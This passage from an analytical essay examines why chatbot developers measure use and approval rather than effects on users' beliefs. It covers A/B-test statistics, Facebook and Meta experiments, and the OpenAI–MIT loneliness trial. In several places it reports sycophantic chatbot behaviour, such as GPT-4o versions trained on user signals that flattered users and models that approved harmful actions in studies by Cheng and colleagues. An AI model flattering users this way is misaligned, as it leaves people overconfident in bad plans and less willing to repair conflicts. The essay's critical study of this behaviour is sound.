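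Use is also closely tied to revenue. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reported record numbers of daily and weekly users and said that "adoption drives revenue". *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that OpenAI had predicted nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT that year and needed subscriptions to keep growing to satisfy investors. Missing a user target can also attract press coverage. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) said that ChatGPT had fallen short of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that the company was struggling with subscribers who cancel. Users are unlikely to cancel because a chatbot has made them slightly too confident about a business plan, at least until the business fails.

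Developers can also train on ratings. A thumbs-up applies to a particular reply, so training can make similar replies more likely. If a survey shows that someone has become more confident over three weeks, the developer can't easily tell which of several hundred replies was responsible.

When there is a right answer to check, developers can train on signals other than use and approval. GPT‑5 has a router that sends each request to either a quick model or a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the company trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer and "measured correctness". Correctness can be measured for a math answer but usually not for advice on whether to quit a job, so approval counts for more in the conversations where flattery could do harm.

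These reasons are probably enough to explain why developers started by measuring use and approval, even if they cared what their users believed. They explain less well why a company with hundreds of millions of users would never add a belief survey to an important test.

### How many people a belief test needs

One possible answer is that belief effects are too small to detect at a reasonable cost. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people that a test needs in each group:

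$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the smallest effect the test should be able to detect, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. The rule assumes 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. It also assumes a 5 percent significance level, so a test of two identical versions would show a statistically significant difference 5 percent of the time.

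The 16 comes from those two choices. The difference between the averages of two groups has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, the effect δ must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Setting δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives about 15.7σ²/δ², which people round up to 16σ²/δ².

Suppose half of all users return the next day, and a developer wants to detect a change of one percentage point. Each user either returns or doesn't, so the variance σ² is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The test needs 16 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 40,000 users per group.

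A test of beliefs might look for an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about as large as the reduction in political hostility that Stray and colleagues found. It would need 16 / 0.03² ≈ 17,800 answers per group, fewer than half as many people as the test of return visits needs. But answers are hard to get. If 2 percent of people respond to a survey, a plausible assumption for a pop-up, the developer has to invite about 890,000 people per group, or about 1.8 million in total.

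This would be out of reach for most academics and hard for a company of Chai's size, but not for OpenAI. ChatGPT reached one billion active users in July 2026, according to *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026), so the survey would go to about 0.2 percent of them. Schechner and colleagues report that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers to compare millions of times a day. The whole belief survey would take fewer requests than one day of those comparisons, so the difficulty of surveying enough people can't be the main reason that OpenAI leaves beliefs out.

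A better statistical objection is nonresponse bias. Random assignment makes the two invited groups alike, but the people who answer may still differ. In the café example, half the planners are confident, with an average of 80 out of 100, and half are doubtful, with an average of 40. The admiring chatbot might change nobody's mind but make confident planners slightly more likely to answer surveys and doubtful planners slightly less likely. If 2 percent of both kinds respond with the critical version, the average answer is 60. If 2.2 percent of the confident and 1.8 percent of the doubtful respond with the admiring version, the average is (2.2 × 80 + 1.8 × 40) / 4 = 62.

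The survey shows a 2-point rise in confidence even though confidence did not rise. The standard deviation is 20 points, so the false effect is 0.1 standard deviations, more than three times the effect the test was designed to detect. Inviting ten times as many people would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer. Comparing overall response rates would not reveal the problem either, because the rate is 2 percent in both groups.

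The developer can partly solve this by sending the survey first and then randomly assigning only the people who answer it. They would still be unusual, so the result might not hold for everybody, but the two groups would start out alike. The first survey also reduces noise, because people's earlier answers help predict their later ones. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, the developer needs about half as many people (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), or roughly 9,100 per group. Some bias returns if the chatbot's manner affects who skips the second survey, but the response rate should be far above 2 percent because these people have already agreed to take part.

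A belief survey is slower and messier than a count of return visits, so a product team that has to choose between five candidates by the end of the week can reasonably decide not to rely on one. But these drawbacks are a poor reason never to run one, and social media companies have run surveys inside their own experiments.

OpenAI may also already have a way to measure at least one attitude, users' trust. When it began testing ads in ChatGPT, it had a business reason to worry that users would trust the product less. A March 2026 update to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports "no impact on consumer trust metrics". The update doesn't define these metrics, and they could be inferred from behavior. If they come from surveys, OpenAI can track an attitude during a live test when the result matters to it.

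### Privacy and the risk of teaching persuasion

Asking people what they believe is more intrusive than counting their visits. A developer that surveyed users about politics, religion or their health would hold sensitive answers that a leak or subpoena could expose, so it has good reason to choose its questions and store the answers carefully. To compare averages, though, the developer needs only each answer and the version the person used, and can delete the link to the account. Many users have also told the chatbot far more in conversation than a survey would ask.

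Developers already study those conversations. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, using what it calls a privacy-preserving method. It looked for conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality or that showed signs that the user was vulnerable. A company that does this can't easily argue that asking users a voluntary question about their confidence is too intrusive.

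Persuasion is a more serious concern. Developers tend to train on what they measure, as Chai did with continued conversations and OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings. A company that recorded which version most convinced users of something could use that data to train a more persuasive chatbot. Advertising could increase the temptation to do so. OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, but it tells advertisers that people often use ChatGPT while "working toward a decision". Data on which replies change people's decisions would be valuable to a company that sells such ads. Someone with this concern could reasonably prefer that developers never collect the data.

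A chatbot can change people's beliefs whether or not anyone measures the change. A developer that doesn't measure it can't deliberately train for persuasion, but it also can't notice when it has done so by accident. A developer could measure belief change, show the results only to the people who approve launches, and keep those results out of training. That would solve most of the problem if the developer kept to the rule, but outsiders couldn't easily check whether it did.

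Companies would also have to decide which effects on belief are bad. If someone planning a café goes from 50 to 80 percent sure it will succeed, the chatbot may have misled them, or it may have helped them see that the plan was good. A company that tried to judge this for every topic would be deciding what its users ought to think. It could avoid some of the difficulty by using questions with known answers, such as facts that users can look up, and checking whether people become more accurate or only more certain. It could also ask people a few months later whether they regret a decision. Counting return visits avoids all these choices, because product teams rarely disagree that more visits are better.

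### OpenAI's case for return visits

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. Less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a return shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It does not give privacy or persuasion as a reason for tracking return visits. OpenAI says its goals are aligned with its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe "for the long haul". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company calls its aim "healthy engagement".

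This argument is plausible because people can switch from ChatGPT to Gemini or Claude in seconds, and a chatbot that kept giving them bad answers would lose many of them. Chai's experiments suggest that ordinary quality affects how much people use a chatbot. When Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3 percent shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6 percent shorter. Their 30-day test also supports OpenAI's distinction between time spent and return visits. The reward model that did most for conversation length did least for retention, so a company could pursue return visits without trying to lengthen conversations.

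But people also return to things for reasons other than usefulness. In Phang and colleagues' trial, heavier users were lonelier, so frequent use doesn't necessarily mean that someone is doing well, whether or not the use caused the loneliness.

Good advice can reduce return visits. If ChatGPT talks someone out of opening a café that would fail, that person has no more questions about cafés. If it calls the plan brave, the same person may come back for months with questions about leases, menus, staff and debt. The person may find ChatGPT useful on each visit in either case, but the second answer would score higher on a count of visits.

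OpenAI could check its argument by testing whether versions that raise return visits also help people finish what they came to do. In its August post, OpenAI said it was improving how it measured "real-world usefulness over the long term", but it didn't describe a measure.

Two months later, return visits had become a target. In October 2025, Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

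This doesn't literally contradict the August post. A daily user can spend one minute or five hours with ChatGPT, so the company can aim for more daily users while caring little about time spent. In its January 2026 advertising principles, OpenAI repeated that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and added that it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue. That may well be true, but it leaves open how hard the company optimizes for getting users to come back.

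In August, OpenAI treated return as a sign of usefulness. Making it a target still matters, because a team that has to raise the number will look for anything that raises it, and usefulness is only one option. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A/B tests make the search quick. A test with only 6,400 people per group would detect a 5 percent increase in daily return, from 50 percent of users to 52.5 percent.

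Before Turley's memo, OpenAI had made GPT‑5 less flattering for safety reasons, and some users complained that it was colder. In the memo, Turley raised that loss of appeal alongside a growth goal. Employees who read it would have learned that a safer model that people liked less was a problem to solve within three months. This doesn't show that OpenAI was ready to give up the safety gains, because a company can try to make a chatbot warmer without making it agree with delusions.

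On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red", which OpenAI's operating chief, Brad Lightcap, described to Fortune (2025) as "a way of forcing company focus". Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier, and Goldman reports that Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October. Altman's memo told staff to put ChatGPT ahead of other projects. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT*, its aims included making ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personalized and able to answer a wider range of questions. Most of this would benefit users. Altman also delayed the company's advertising plans, which suggests that OpenAI was not interested only in quick revenue.

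The memo's call to make better use of user signals is worrying. Schechner and colleagues contrast these signals with professional evaluations of the chatbot's responses. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted OpenAI "at the top of things like LM arena". LM Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer, so OpenAI's competitors were also judged on approval.

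None of the memo lines quoted in these articles sets a target for engagement. Schechner and colleagues connected user signals with daily use, relying partly on the employee who remembered a "wow" bump. The memo is therefore good evidence that OpenAI chose to rely more on approval, but weaker evidence that it did so to increase ChatGPT use. Altman knew about the GPT‑4o episode, so he must have considered the risk acceptable.

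We can't tell from growth figures whether the plan worked. In February 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10 percent a month, according to CNA's *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports*. But ChatGPT had 900 million users that month and took another five months to reach a billion, or about 2 percent growth a month. OpenAI also released new models and faced new competitors during this period, so we can learn little about the effect of any one change by comparing months.

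### How well ratings track users' interests

A rating records how someone feels about a reply soon after reading it. That is often enough when the request was to fix a spreadsheet formula, because the user can see whether the formula works. To rate the café plan, the user would have to guess how the next two years will go.

Ratings are also of limited use. On Chai's app, 84 percent of rated replies got four stars, so the ratings did little to distinguish among good replies. Irvine and colleagues trained one reward model to predict four-star ratings. It lengthened conversations by 1.2 percent, give or take 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. Reward models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by about 9 or 10 percent. This suggests that ratings help mainly by identifying bad replies, and that top ratings add little.

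Schechner and colleagues write that prerelease versions of GPT‑4o trained heavily on user signals did well with users but improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. Users were evidently responding to something other than greater ability. They may have liked clearer explanations or a kinder tone, which are reasonable things to want, or flattery, and a preference score doesn't distinguish between these.

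Even honest and well-informed ratings would miss rare harms, because an A/B test compares averages. The figures in *Who's in Charge?* imply that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them (0.076 percent) would have a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. About 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The study counts potential for harm, and harm seemed to have happened less often. About 40 percent of the study's conversations were about software development, which carried minimal risk, so averaging over all conversations dilutes the signal from rare harms even further.

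Suppose a new version doubles the share of severe conversations from 0.076 to 0.152 percent, and 10 percent of conversations already get a thumbs-down. Even if every user in the additional severe conversations recognized the problem and gave a thumbs-down, the overall thumbs-down rate would rise only to 10.076 percent. By the rule of thumb, the developer would need about 2.5 million rated conversations per group to detect that change. If the users enjoyed those conversations, as people who receive flattery often do, their ratings would make the new version look better.

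The developer could instead search the conversations directly. A classifier that reliably finds severe cases would detect the same doubling with about 32,000 conversations per group, roughly one-eightieth as many, and nobody would have to answer a survey. Anthropic has the kind of tool needed, and OpenAI measured sycophancy in live conversations when it tested GPT‑5. A real classifier would make mistakes, which would raise the number needed. It would also find only what appears in the conversation, so it would miss someone who became certain of a bad plan and signed a lease without mentioning it.

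## Company experiments that measured feelings, votes and beliefs

Between 2010 and 2020, Facebook tested how changes to its pages affected whether people voted, how cheerful their posts were and how they felt about the other political party. OpenAI has published one comparable trial, on loneliness and emotional dependence.

### Votes in the 2010 election

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a message about voting at the top of the News Feed, the page where people see their friends' posts. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how Facebook randomly divided the American adults who logged in that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a reminder to vote, a link for finding their polling place, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already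 clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. Users didn't know the message was part of an experiment, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How A Facebook Experiment Increased Real World Election Turnout*.

People may click "I Voted" to look good, because their friends can see it. The researchers therefore also matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher (standard error 0.17) among people who saw a message with their friends' pictures than among people who saw no message. The message without pictures had no measurable effect on turnout.

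Adding the pictures raised clicks on the button by 2.08 points but voting by 0.39 points. If Facebook had used clicks to measure voting, it would have overestimated the effect about fivefold.

Facebook could have measured the effect on voting more precisely by withholding the message from more people. If the matched users were spread evenly, only about 63,000 of them were in the group that saw no message. Splitting all 6.3 million matched users equally between the picture message and no message would have reduced the standard error to about a fifth. But half of Facebook's American users would have missed a message that the company presumably thought was worth sending.

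Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, about 60,000 from people who responded to it directly and 280,000 from their close friends. They estimated the effect on friends by comparing the friends of people who saw the pictures with the friends of people who saw no message. For each close friend who saw the pictures, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Chance alone would usually have produced a figure between −0.18 and 0.17, so the 280,000 estimate rests on a result only slightly outside the range of chance.

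Five of the seven researchers were at the University of California, San Diego, and two worked at Facebook. The company repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017), published in a journal more than four years after the election, again found a significant increase in voting.

Because the researchers used voting records instead of a survey, they didn't have to worry that one group would be more willing to answer questions. A chatbot company could use the same method for decisions that leave a public record, such as registering a business. However, it would have to link people's names to what they did after a private conversation, which many users would find more intrusive than a check of whether they voted.

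### Emotional words in 2012

Facebook's best-known experiment ran for one week in January 2012 and included 689,003 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions spread between people without face-to-face contact. Facebook hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some users, and a share of those containing negative words from others. The share ranged from 10 to 90 percent, depending on the user, and people could still find the hidden posts on their friends' pages.

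Each group needed its own comparison group because positive posts were more common than negative ones. About 47 percent of posts contained a positive word and 22 percent a negative one, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed 4.7 percent of a person's feed, while hiding a tenth of the negative posts removed 2.2 percent. The comparison groups lost similar shares of their posts at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of losing emotional posts from the effect of having less to read.

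The software then counted emotional words in what users wrote, without anyone reading the posts. Hiding positive posts lowered the share of positive words by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and raised the share of negative words by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts lowered the share of negative words by 0.07 points and raised that of positive words by 0.06. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations.

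People also wrote 3.3 percent fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts and 0.3 percent fewer when it hid negative ones. Kramer and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, so Facebook had both a commercial and a scientific reason to run it.

Whether the experiment measured feelings is less certain. Someone who sees fewer happy posts might write in a more serious tone to fit in without being any sadder. Kramer and colleagues argue that people weren't just copying their friends, because people also used more positive words when negative posts were hidden. But that effect was tiny, at 0.008 standard deviations, and people matching their tone to the mood of the page could also have produced it.

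Kramer, who worked at Facebook, ran the experiment and analyzed the data. His two coauthors, who were at Cornell University during the study, helped design it and write the paper.

### Whether Facebook should have asked

When the paper came out in June 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had deliberately altered the emotional content of users' feeds without telling them. The researchers had written that users gave informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account. But people who agree to a general policy don't learn from it that the company may hide their friends' good news for a week to see how they react, and they have no way to refuse.

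The next month, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that under US research policy, asking for consent and letting people opt out are best practice in most cases. Facebook didn't have to follow that policy because it was a private company. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project was outside its authority because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

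In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, the bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015) argues that critics were judging experiments by a stricter standard than ordinary product changes, a mistake she calls the "A/B illusion". People are more suspicious of a company that randomly gives users one of two versions than of a company that gives everyone one version without testing it. Yet users don't consent to the untested version either, and nobody learns whether it hurt them. Meyer thinks companies should test their products continually and sometimes have a moral duty to do so.

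In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found that people often called an experiment comparing two policies inappropriate even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* describes a competing study by Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn, who found that people don't object to company experiments as such. An experiment bothered people about as much as the worst version it tests would.

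The competing explanation fits the Facebook case fairly well, since few people would want a feed that hides their friends' good news. The results suggested that such a feed harms users, but this wasn't obvious before the experiment. Some researchers thought that seeing other people's happiness made users feel worse about their own lives, in which case hiding happy posts would have helped them.

Meyer (2018), in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study – and Fail to Study – Their Customers*, says that random assignment is usually unfair only if there is good evidence beforehand that one version is significantly better or worse for people. Random assignment wrongly takes away a choice only if people had a right to that choice outside the experiment. She also warns that a company's interests can differ from its users' even when the users seem to be getting what they want. Someone may want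 a second helping of cake and also wish they cared more about their health. Likewise, someone planning a café may enjoy praise but wish they were the kind of person who listens to criticism.

OpenAI's HH update shows both the strength and the limits of Meyer's argument. OpenAI exposed a small number of people to HH in the A/B test, then everyone in the release. If flattery is harmful, the release did far more harm than the test, although it would probably have attracted much less criticism as an experiment. But the test didn't protect users, because OpenAI took their approval as a reason to go ahead. A test is better for users than an untested release only if it can detect the harm and the company is willing to act on the results.

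Meyer's comparison also shows only that testing without consent is no worse than changing the product without consent, not that either is acceptable. Meyer says separate consent for every test isn't usually feasible for large companies. By 2016, Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year, and Kohavi et al. write that Microsoft now runs 100,000. A company could still ask for consent to the few tests that measure mood or political views. It wouldn't have to tell people which version they were getting, just as patients can agree to a drug trial without knowing whether they'll get the drug or a placebo.

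Companies can also change a policy quickly when users object. In December 2016, the note-taking service Evernote announced that selected employees could read users' notes to check its machine learning, unless users opted out. After complaints, it promised to read only the notes of users who opted in.

### Political attitudes in 2020

Facebook did ask for consent in its largest published project on political attitudes. Before the 2020 presidential election, its parent company, now called Meta, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments. Meta invited Facebook and Instagram users to take part, randomly assigned those who agreed to different versions of their feeds, and surveyed them several times.

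Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied about 23,400 people on Facebook and 21,400 on Instagram. For three months, some of them saw the newest posts first instead of posts selected by the platform's algorithm. People with the algorithmic feed spent 73 percent more time on Facebook than the average American user, while people with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more, so the change reduced time spent by about a fifth. People with the chronological feed also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Yet the researchers found no significant effect on how much people disliked the other party, how extreme their views on issues were, or how much they knew about politics.

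The chronological feed greatly reduced use but made no clear difference to political attitudes, so a company's view of the feed would have depended on which of the two it measured. A large effect on use doesn't imply a large effect on beliefs, and the same may be true of chatbots.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a second experiment, which lasted about as long. The researchers showed about 23,400 people roughly a third less content from sources that shared their politics. They also found no detectable change in political attitudes on any of eight measures. But trials of this size could still miss an effect as small as the 0.03 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues later found.

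Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out a problem with the algorithm that Guess and colleagues used for comparison. Facebook had temporarily changed it around the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud, so people in the comparison group saw less misinformation for part of the study than they would have under the usual algorithm. Guess and colleagues stood by their results, replying that the study had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that the results might have differed with another algorithm.

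Both sides have a point. The random assignment was sound, so the study gives a fair comparison of the two feeds that people saw in those months. But it can't show that Facebook's usual algorithm has no effect on political attitudes, because the company made that algorithm safer during the study. A published chatbot experiment could have the same weakness. OpenAI changed HH's system prompt within days of its release, and readers of a three-month trial would need a record of every such change to know what the researchers compared.

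The academics had unusually strong protections. They published their research plans in advance, took no pay from Meta and had the final say over what the papers said. Meta had promised not to block a paper because of its findings. But Meta paid for the research and kept the raw data, and its staff did much of the work with that data. Michael Wagner, a political communication researcher who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, called this arrangement "independence by permission". He judged the research trustworthy but didn't think future collaborations should copy the arrangement, because Meta had set the terms.

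### Loneliness and dependence in the OpenAI and MIT trial

Concern about ChatGPT's new voice mode in 2024 led to OpenAI's four-week trial with the MIT Media Lab. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that testers thanked the voice more often than they had thanked the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" at the end. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before, and one researcher compared the project to "going into the darkness trying to see what you find".

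*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. All participants used GPT‑4o. The researchers assigned them to text or one of the two voices and randomly gave them one of three kinds of conversation, which made nine groups. Some people could talk about anything, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others received an impersonal one, such as how history shaped modern technology.

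Participants filled out standard questionnaires on four outcomes: loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life. To measure dependence, for example, participants might rate how upset they would be if they couldn't use the chatbot.

The differences between the groups were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, people who used the neutral voice scored 0.04 points lower than text users, and people who used the engaging voice scored 0.03 points lower. On a dependence scale from 1 to 5, the two voice groups scored 0.07 and 0.11 points lower than text users. People who talked about personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

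These comparisons are less reliable than they look because the researchers adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day, which itself depended on the version they got. Daily use averaged 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, so someone who used the chatbot for six minutes a day was typical in the engaging voice group but unusually keen in the text group. Comparing people with equal usage therefore partly compares different kinds of people, even though the researchers assigned the versions at random.

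Users weren't randomly assigned to heavier or lighter use, so other differences between them may explain these results. A one-standard-deviation increase in daily use was associated with a 0.03-point increase in loneliness and a 0.10-point increase in dependence. These are about 0.04 and 0.14 standard deviations of participants' starting scores.

The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the beginning, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that lonely people were heavy users from the start. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, even if ChatGPT had no effect on their loneliness. Researchers could address this by randomly limiting some people's daily use.

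Average loneliness also fell slightly over the four weeks. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot, the end of the holidays or something else was responsible. The final sample included only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers removed people who missed three days in a row, wrote too little or returned their questionnaires late, so the results may not apply to less conscientious users.

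The researchers compared two behavior policies, since the neutral and engaging voices had different system prompts. The policies differed in how expressive and responsive the chatbot was, and neither told it to be more or less willing to agree with users. The trial therefore can't show how a flattering chatbot affects people. A trial about values would have given some people a chatbot that criticizes bad plans and others one that praises such plans.

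Even so, the results are relevant to OpenAI's choices because a design that increased use didn't measurably harm the average participant, at least over four weeks. People used the engaging voice about 11 percent longer per day than the neutral one, and OpenAI and MIT Media Lab report in their joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes.

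In a separate study of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI used software to look for signs of emotion in conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Most conversations showed no signs of emotion, but a small group of heavy voice users had many emotional conversations and were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab warned that effects on such a small group might not show up in platform-wide averages. OpenAI had already published this warning when it released HH, relying on average results from an A/B test.

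Four of the trial's eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The company provided the accounts and removed personal information from the conversations before giving them to MIT. As with Facebook's experiments, the outside researchers depended on the company for their data. But they had registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it easier for others to notice if the published paper left out an unfavorable result.

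### The study Meta didn't publish

Court filings from November 2025 described a Meta study called Project Mercury. Lawyers for American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies had obtained internal documents. According to The National's *Meta buried causal evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook. An internal document said that people who stopped for a week "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison".

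According to the filings, Meta neither published this result nor continued the research. Internally, the company said the "existing media narrative" about Facebook had tainted the findings. Carrier Management (2025) reports that a staff member privately insisted they were valid. The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, responded that the study was flawed. According to Fast Company, he said the company was disappointed by the failure to overcome "expectation effects", not by the result itself. People who quit Facebook know they have quit, and if they have read that Facebook is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and report that they do.

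This is a reasonable scientific objection, since researchers can't secretly stop someone from using Facebook. It could explain some or all of the improvement. But it doesn't explain why Meta kept the study private, because the company could have published the result with that warning.

Meta also took part in a similar experiment the same year, as part of the election project. Researchers paid some Facebook users to stay off the platform for six weeks and others to stay off for only one. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) found that the longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations. Expectations could have affected that result too, but it still became public.

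The evidence about Project Mercury comes from lawyers who chose which documents to quote. The quoted passages don't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement was large or trivial. The passages support the claim that Meta stopped work on an unwelcome result more strongly than the claim that Facebook causes serious harm.

Chatbot developers can avoid the problem Stone raised by comparing two versions of a chatbot. Everyone keeps using the product, and users needn't know which version they have. If users of an admiring version become more confident about their business plans than users of a critical one, the groups' general expectations about AI can't explain the difference, because both groups started with the same expectations.

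### What chatbot developers could copy

| Experiment | Length | Outcome beyond use | Company's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting message, 2010 | One day | Votes in public records | Ran the experiment with academics, two of seven authors |
| Emotional posts, 2012 | One week | Emotional words | Ran the experiment and analyzed the data |
| Chronological feed, 2020 | Three months | Political attitudes in surveys | Paid for the research and kept the raw data, but couldn't veto findings |
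| Project Mercury, 2020 | One week off Facebook | Self-reported mood | Ended the work without publishing it |
| ChatGPT trial, published 2025 | Four weeks | Loneliness and dependence in questionnaires | Provided accounts and data, four of eleven authors |

Several of these methods would work for chatbots now. The software that counted emotional words in 2012 could count how often users write "definitely" or "I'm not sure" about their plans. This measure would be crude, since people can copy a chatbot's confident style without becoming more confident, but it would cost almost nothing and wouldn't require a survey. OpenAI has gone further by giving questionnaires to ChatGPT users. It published the MIT trial about a month before it released HH, so it already knew how to measure dependence.

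Time is a bigger obstacle than technology, because a four-week trial takes too long to help choose between candidates before a release. But OpenAI's major personality updates to GPT‑4o came roughly ten weeks apart, so it could have kept a holdout group on the previous version after a release and surveyed both groups a month later. This wouldn't have prevented a bad release, but it could have helped the company decide whether to keep the update.

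OpenAI and MIT paid participants $100 each for completing the trial, or about $98,000 for the final sample. At the same rate, a test large enough to detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would need about 17,800 people per group and cost about $3.6 million in payments, which would be modest for a large developer.

Publishing an experiment may harm a company more than running it. Facebook attracted years of criticism because it published the 2012 study, but would have attracted none if it had run the same experiment and said nothing. A company that finds harm also gives evidence to its critics and opposing lawyers. Executives can therefore reasonably conclude that it is safer not to measure feelings and beliefs, or to keep the results private.

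Outside coauthors only partly solve this problem. They can choose better outcomes and object to misleading analyses, but they can study only what the company agrees to test. The rules of the 2020 project would help more. An AI developer could publish its plan before an experiment, let academics decide what to report and promise in advance not to block the result. Outsiders would then know about the experiment even if its results never appeared. The company would still decide which experiments to run, unless the law gave outsiders some access to its internal tests.

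## Outside experiments on what sycophancy does to people

Since 2025, several academic groups have randomly assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots and then asked those people what they believed. OpenAI has not reported doing this when it tested HH. The academic results seem to conflict, partly because the chatbots used for comparison with the sycophantic ones differed greatly between studies.

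### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models, including GPT‑4o, Claude and Gemini, approved of what users had done. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the forum had decided that they were. On average, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time. They also approved of 47 percent of harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

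These percentages leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions were clear either way, so roughly a tenth of all replies clearly approved (0.47 × 1,432 / 6,560). The paper's best-known figure, that models affirm users 49 percent more often than people do, is probably a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase, because the human approval rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero.

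The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they were the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The sycophantic chatbot approved of users about as often as leading commercial models did. Afterward, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how the sycophantic version affected these ratings.

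| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In the live experiment, the average rating for being in the right was about 5.2 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

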